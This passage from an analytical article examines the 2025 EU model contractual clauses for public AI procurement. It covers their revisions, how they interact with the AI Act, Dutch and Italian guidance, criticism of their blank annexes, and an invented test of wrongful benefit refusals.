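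Article 6 also became narrower. The system once had to be transparent enough for the buyer to "reasonably understand the system's functioning", and the measures in Annex E were supposed to help the buyer explain decisions to the people concerned. Now the system only has to be transparent enough for the buyer to interpret the output and use it appropriately, as in the Act. An official might know that a score of 80 means "urgent" without knowing why the system gave that score.

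This makes the change to the high-risk version's duty to help explain decisions (Article 13 in 2023, now Article 14) more serious, because that duty is no longer standard. The new wording follows the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act, which covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A buyer that leaves out Article 14 now has neither the old wording of Article 6 nor a specific duty on the supplier to help with explanations.

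Two of the changes favour the buyer. A new, optional Article 12 covers fundamental rights impact assessments. The buyer can also demand the documents of the quality management system, which is now mandatory, as is the conformity assessment. Article 13, on corrective action, is the old Article 12 almost unchanged.

Calling the update "minor" therefore understates its effect. It strengthened the supplier's internal controls but weakened the default protection for people who want to know why a public body decided against them. Sanchez-Graells's complaint that the annexes give buyers little help is more convincing.

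### Contract duties and duties under the Act

Okoro and Radeljić explain that the parties can divide tasks by contract but cannot decide who counts as the provider or the deployer under the AI Act. This matters because the clauses assume that the supplier is the provider, as Marxen notes.

For example, a city that commissions a system and puts it into use under its own name may be the provider, and would then have to meet the Act's duties for providers even though the contract calls it the Public Organisation. The supplier's conformity assessment under Article 11 would help the city gather evidence but would not replace the assessment the Act requires.

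A buyer can also become a provider later. Suppose a city buys a document-summarising tool under the light version and then uses it to rank job applicants. By changing the purpose, the city may take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system. Its contract would offer little help, because the supplier promised only a system suited to summarising documents.

Even where the supplier is the provider, its duties under the contract and the Act can differ. Marxen points out that Article 9(9) of the Act requires providers to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18. Article 2 of the clauses copies much of Article 9, which covers risk management, but omits this duty. A school that buys a system to assess pupils should add the duty to the contract.

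Marxen also notes that the clauses don't cover systems subject to Article 50 of the Act. That article requires, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with certain AI systems, unless this is obvious. According to Okoro and Radeljić, these transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The light version clearly suits public chatbots, but a buyer should add a term requiring the supplier to build in the necessary notice.

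### How long will buyers need the clauses?

The Commentary presents the clauses as a temporary measure until the Act is fully applicable. The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so buyers have to rely on their contracts for another 16 months for listed uses and another year for AI in regulated products.

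The period may be longer for systems already in use. The Act's 2024 text generally exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before its high-risk rules applied, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A city that buys one before the new start date could depend mainly on its contract for several years.

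Buyers have reason to use the high-risk version during this period because the law does not yet require most of what it contains, though suppliers may resist it for the same reason. If the contract will still be running when the Act's duties begin, the buyer should also make the supplier responsible for any work needed to comply by then. The clauses do not specify who pays for work that goes beyond the contract.

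The clauses have no expiry date and last as long as the agreement. They will remain useful after the high-risk duties begin, because the Act does not give buyers the same rights to data, audits and indemnities. The light version will be especially useful in the long term because the Act will not impose the high-risk requirements on systems that are not high-risk. A buyer that wants those requirements to apply to such a system will always need a contract.

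### The Act's separate model terms for suppliers of components

The MCC-AI are separate from the model terms mentioned in Article 25(4) of the Act. That article applies earlier in the supply chain, when the provider of a high-risk system obtains tools, components or services from another company. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. Companies that offer components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

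The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI, may recommend voluntary terms for these agreements and must publish them free of charge, according to the text of *Article 25(4)* on myctrl.tools. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Office had not yet done so.

These agreements still matter to public buyers. If a supplier builds a recruitment system on another company's language model, the city's contract binds only the supplier. Punzi and colleagues warn that if the model's developer provides incomplete information, the system's provider may be unable to show compliance and the deployer may find it harder to oversee the system. Annex C of both versions requires the supplier to describe its licences and other contracts for such components. The city should ask for this description with the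 bid, while it can still choose a supplier with better access to the information.

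## Who uses the clauses, and how well do they protect a buyer?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the contracts that include the MCC-AI or identified a tender that attaches them. The Public Buyers Community invited public bodies to pilot the 2023 clauses and send feedback, but its page on AI procurement lists no pilots or results.

Some buyers may still be using the clauses, but their use is hard to trace because tender documents are spread across many national and regional platforms, and a buyer can copy an article without naming its source. It is even harder to find out what happens after the parties sign. In Spain, for example, the law doesn't require anything to be published about how a supplier performs a public contract unless the parties modify the contract.

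### Tenders with related terms

The closest evidence comes from TenderNed, the Dutch government's tender platform, and concerns Amsterdam's terms, the predecessor of the EU clauses. The files there include *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*, a set of model provisions for municipalities that use algorithms, and two undated drafts by the city (Gemeente Amsterdam). One draft, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT voor het rechtvaardig gebruik*, supplements GIBIT, the standard IT purchasing terms of Dutch municipalities. The other, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI voor het rechtvaardig gebruik*, supplements a different set of purchasing terms.

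Dutch buyers have therefore probably sent bidders terms like these. The files do not show whether any supplier signed them or any city enforced them.

The Amsterdam terms also differ from the EU clauses in scope. They cover any software that automatically makes predictions, takes decisions or gives advice using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic, whether or not it counts as AI under the AI Act. A supplier that accepted the Amsterdam terms might still object to the quality management system and conformity assessment in MCC-AI-High-Risk.

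### National guidance

The Netherlands has gone furthest in adapting the clauses. PIANOo (2024), the Dutch government's centre of expertise on procurement, published a module on high-risk AI for ARBIT, the state's standard IT contract terms. Like the EU clauses, the module has a Section B on essential requirements, which starts with risk management in Article 2.

A buyer that already uses ARBIT should find this module easier to attach than the EU original, because the drafters wrote it for ARBIT. Sanchez-Graells complained that the Commentary gave buyers little help with attaching the EU clauses to a main contract. But the module dates from May 2024, before the EU adopted the AI Act, so a buyer should compare it with the 2025 clauses before using it.

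Dutch guidance also recommends the EU clauses themselves. Van Dooren and Siersema (2025), in *Het kopen of laten ontwikkelen van algoritmes en AI*, advise procurement staff to check their specifications against standard purchasing terms, and name both the Commission's clauses and the ARBIT module. They warn that standard terms are generic and that a lawyer will have to draft different provisions on some subjects. Their guide describes the position at the end of 2024, so it refers to the 2023 edition of the clauses. In a factsheet for public buyers, the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2025) links to PIANOo's page on contract terms for AI. These recommendations don't show how many buyers follow them.

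Italy has so far concentrated instead on bidders' use of AI. In April 2026 its anti-corruption authority, ANAC, revised the model tender rules for goods and services contracts above the EU thresholds. ANAC's *Delibera n. 148 del 1° aprile 2026* (2026) requires bidders to declare whether they used AI to prepare their technical offer and whether they will use it to perform the contract. They must also guarantee that this use complies with the AI Act, Italy's 2025 law on AI and data protection law. Professionals who offer intellectual services must ensure that the work remains mainly human.

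The decision does not mention the MCC-AI. Its declarations cover bidders' own use of AI, so a cleaning company that drafts its bid with a chatbot now has to disclose this. They do not give a city that buys an AI system any test reports or audit rights, so the city still needs contract terms.

AgID, Italy's agency for digital government, has published draft guidelines on buying AI, *Bozza di linee guida per il procurement di IA nella Pubblica Amministrazione* (2026). The draft calls for contract clauses that give public bodies adequate insight into how a system works. The EU clauses would serve that aim, but the draft's opening lists of reference laws and guidelines do not include them.

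Lawyers outside the EU also know of the clauses. *Inventaire des questions juridiques liées à l'intelligence artificielle dans les marchés publics* (Larouche and Lunardi, 2026) compares legal systems for public buyers in Quebec and cites the clauses as the EU's way of putting the AI Act's requirements into public contracts. The citation is little evidence that buyers use them.

### Private companies

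Several lawyers recommend the clauses to private companies. Wall writes that they are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private AI contracts, but he gives no figures. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* contains nearly the same sentence, so the two don't count as independent observations. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Publishes Updated Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement* (2025), a law firm's notice, also calls the clauses a useful tool for private buyers.

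Covington notes in Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* that the market has no standard approach to AI contract terms, since much depends on the use and the technology. It treats the EU clauses as one of several attempts to provide a model.

Private buyers would probably take only parts of the text. Wall gives the example of a company that buys a system to predict demand or stock levels. The AI Act may not class the system as high-risk, but a bad forecast could cost the company a lot of money. Wall thinks much of the light version would help such a buyer, who might also add the conformity assessment from the high-risk version. He advises suppliers to work out which measures they can honestly promise before a customer asks. Selective copying would leave few traces, so private use would be difficult to measure.

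### The case against: blank annexes

Sanchez-Graells makes the main criticism, arguing that the clauses leave out the most important part of the contract. The duties on transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security rely on qualified words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate", and the annexes that should make these words precise are blank or nearly blank. He also objected that the 2023 text required a technical explanation of an output, which may mean little to the person affected.

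Sanchez-Graells thinks the missing content will probably come from technical standards, negotiation with the supplier, or proposals in bidders' offers. He thinks the buyer becomes a "rule-taker" in all three cases.

He doubts that the standards bodies' procedures ensure a high level of protection, and he points out that a goal such as transparency is hard to turn into a testable requirement. He calls this reliance on standards "regulatory tunnelling": the law refers to the contract, the contract refers to a standard, and the people who draft the standard make the real decisions about protecting citizens.

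Buyers are also at a disadvantage in negotiation, because the supplier usually understands the technology better. In his view, only a few highly skilled buyers could write demanding annexes, and they would probably have come up with similar clauses without a template. So the clauses add little for experts, and other buyers may wrongly believe that attaching them is enough to protect them.

He blames the wider policy of regulating AI through contracts more than the drafting. He made the same objection to model clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, a British association. The customer-friendly version of those clauses relies on a definition of "Good Industry Practice" that the parties must write themselves, so a supplier could accept the clause and then weaken it through the definition. He wants binding standards instead, with an independent authority that approves public purchases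 of AI. Larouche and Lunardi share his doubts about procurement, arguing that public buyers typically lack the technical knowledge, market power and incentives to influence how private companies use AI beyond what general law requires.

Standards will still matter under the 2025 text, even though it no longer ties logging to them. European bodies were writing harmonised standards for the AI Act when van Dooren and Siersema published their guide, and a supplier that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the Act. In a dispute about whether accuracy was "appropriate" under the contract, the supplier would surely cite the same standard. A buyer that wants more than the standard requires has to write it into the annex.

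The choice of tender procedure also affects who sets the terms. Van Dooren and Siersema explain that buyers cannot negotiate in an open or restricted procedure, the usual choice for an off-the-shelf product, and so have to prescribe much of the solution in advance. A buyer that publishes a blank annex in such a tender cannot negotiate its contents later. It could ask bidders to propose figures and score those figures, provided it also sets a minimum.

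A buyer can use a competitive dialogue to develop the requirements with several candidates when a system needs substantial adaptation. This gives suppliers influence over the terms, as Sanchez-Graells fears, but it also lets the buyer compare what each will promise. The buyer loses this advantage if only one capable supplier takes part.

### The companies behind the supplier

In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, engineers Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) describe the clauses as one of the few compliance approaches that can be adapted to many uses. But they find that the clauses do not distinguish between the obligations of the many actors in the AI Act, and that engineers still need a method for deriving technical requirements from the clauses.

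The first point matters because the clauses bind only the Supplier, which may depend on a model developer for its evidence. Commercial secrecy makes closed models hard to inspect, and even open-source models can be difficult to inspect, as Punzi and colleagues point out. If the Supplier promises documentation that it cannot get from the developer, the city has a claim for breach of contract but still lacks the documentation.

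Kelly and colleagues propose what engineers call design contracts, in which each company guarantees a property of its component provided that certain assumptions hold. Their example is software that recognises traffic signs for a car manufacturer. The supplier can guarantee that the product is explainable only if the recognition component is open to analysis, so being open to analysis becomes a technical requirement for the component's maker.

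A city could use the same reasoning in Annex G. A supplier might promise a low error rate for a benefits system on the assumption that the city's income records are up to date. If nobody writes that assumption down, each side can blame the other when errors increase. The city should list such assumptions next to the promised error rate and say who is responsible for each. Kelly and colleagues demonstrated their method only on the car example, so it is unclear how much work it would take in a public contract.

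### The case for the clauses

One template cannot contain the right figures for every use. An error rate that a city accepts in software that detects potholes would be far too high in software that decides who receives benefits. The Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI* states that buyers need to adapt the clauses to each contract. Sanchez-Graells wants a library of well-developed options for each annex rather than universal figures. Building it would require much more investment than the Commission has made so far.

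In his comments on the Society for Computers and Law's text, Sanchez-Graells also concedes that model clauses help the parties understand who must do what and when, and therefore who bears the cost and risk. But he complains that they leave open how the supplier must meet its obligations.

The clauses are valuable to an inexperienced buyer because they show what to ask for. Even if Annex G is left blank, the supplier must test the system before Delivery, document the results, keep logs and, under the high-risk version, accept audits. A small municipality that signed the supplier's standard terms might get none of this. The law firm Cooley describes the clauses as a baseline level of protection for buyers and a way for suppliers to gain customers' trust. Cooley advises companies in this field, so it is unsurprising that it sees benefits for suppliers, but its point about buyers is sound.

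Sanchez-Graells is probably right that experts gain little. His argument is weaker for a buyer with some competence, such as a city that has a good IT department but has never bought AI. It could use test reports and logs but might not have thought to demand them. A buyer with nobody to read the reports gains less, and his warning about complacency is convincing there. Van Dooren and Siersema recommend a purchasing team that can include a data scientist, an ethicist and a privacy officer alongside the lawyer and the future users.

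A template can also be more specific without setting figures. For instance, the Society for Computers and Law's clauses require the supplier to restore an earlier, working version if the AI malfunctions. A public buyer could add this duty to Annex H, since a stop button alone may leave the buyer without a working service.

### An invented example: a cap on wrongful refusals

In an invented example, a city buys a system that assesses benefit claims and attaches the high-risk version of the clauses. In Annex G, the parties agree that the system may wrongly refuse no more than 2% of eligible claimants. Experienced caseworkers select 1,600 past claims from people who were clearly eligible, and the supplier runs the system on those claims.

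| Eligible claimants | Number tested | Wrongly refused | Rate | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, such as people with irregular income | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | No |
| Everyone else | 1,400 | 20 | 1.4% | Yes |
| Total | 1,600 | 30 | 1.9% | Yes |

The system passes because the cap allows up to 32 wrongful refusals in total. Yet people in the smaller group are three and a half times as likely to lose a benefit they are entitled to. The overall figure does not show this, because the group makes up only an eighth of the test.

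A 2% cap for each group would catch the problem, because it would allow four wrongful refusals among the 200 and the system made ten. If the true rate for this group were 2%, a test of this size would produce ten or more wrongful refusals less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

If the parties had left Annex G blank, the city would still have some protection, because the supplier must look for bias in its data and Annex C requires it to document accuracy for particular groups. An auditor could discover the 5%, but would have no agreed figure to compare it with, and the supplier could argue that 5% is "appropriate" for such a difficult group. The city would have to prove otherwise, perhaps in court, while the system continued to refuse claims.

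Even a completed annex can fail to protect the buyer if the parties choose the wrong measure. A system that approved every claim would never wrongly refuse anyone, so the city also needs a limit on wrongful approvals. The annex should set a minimum number of test cases for each group, because one mistake among 20 people is an error rate of 5%. It should also specify whether the cap applies to the test result or to the system's true error rate. With 30 wrongful refusals in 1,600 cases, the true overall rate could plausibly be between about 1.3% and 2.7%, so passing the test doesn't show that the rate will stay below 2% in use.

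Much of the knowledge needed for this annex is about benefits. Caseworkers know which mistakes do the most harm and which claimants have unusual records, and a statistician can help decide how large the test should be. Sanchez-Graells therefore seems too pessimistic about Annex G, at least for a city that consults its own staff. His criticism is stronger for Annex H, where the parties have to specify protection against attacks such as data poisoning. Few cities employ anyone who could judge whether a supplier's proposed defences are good enough.

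Shared examples would save each city from starting again. AgID plans to publish examples for particular uses, and practical guidance, alongside its *Schema di Capitolato tecnico*, a draft template for AI tender specifications. The Community of Practice could build a similar collection from its pilots by asking buyers for their completed annexes and publishing them with the test results.
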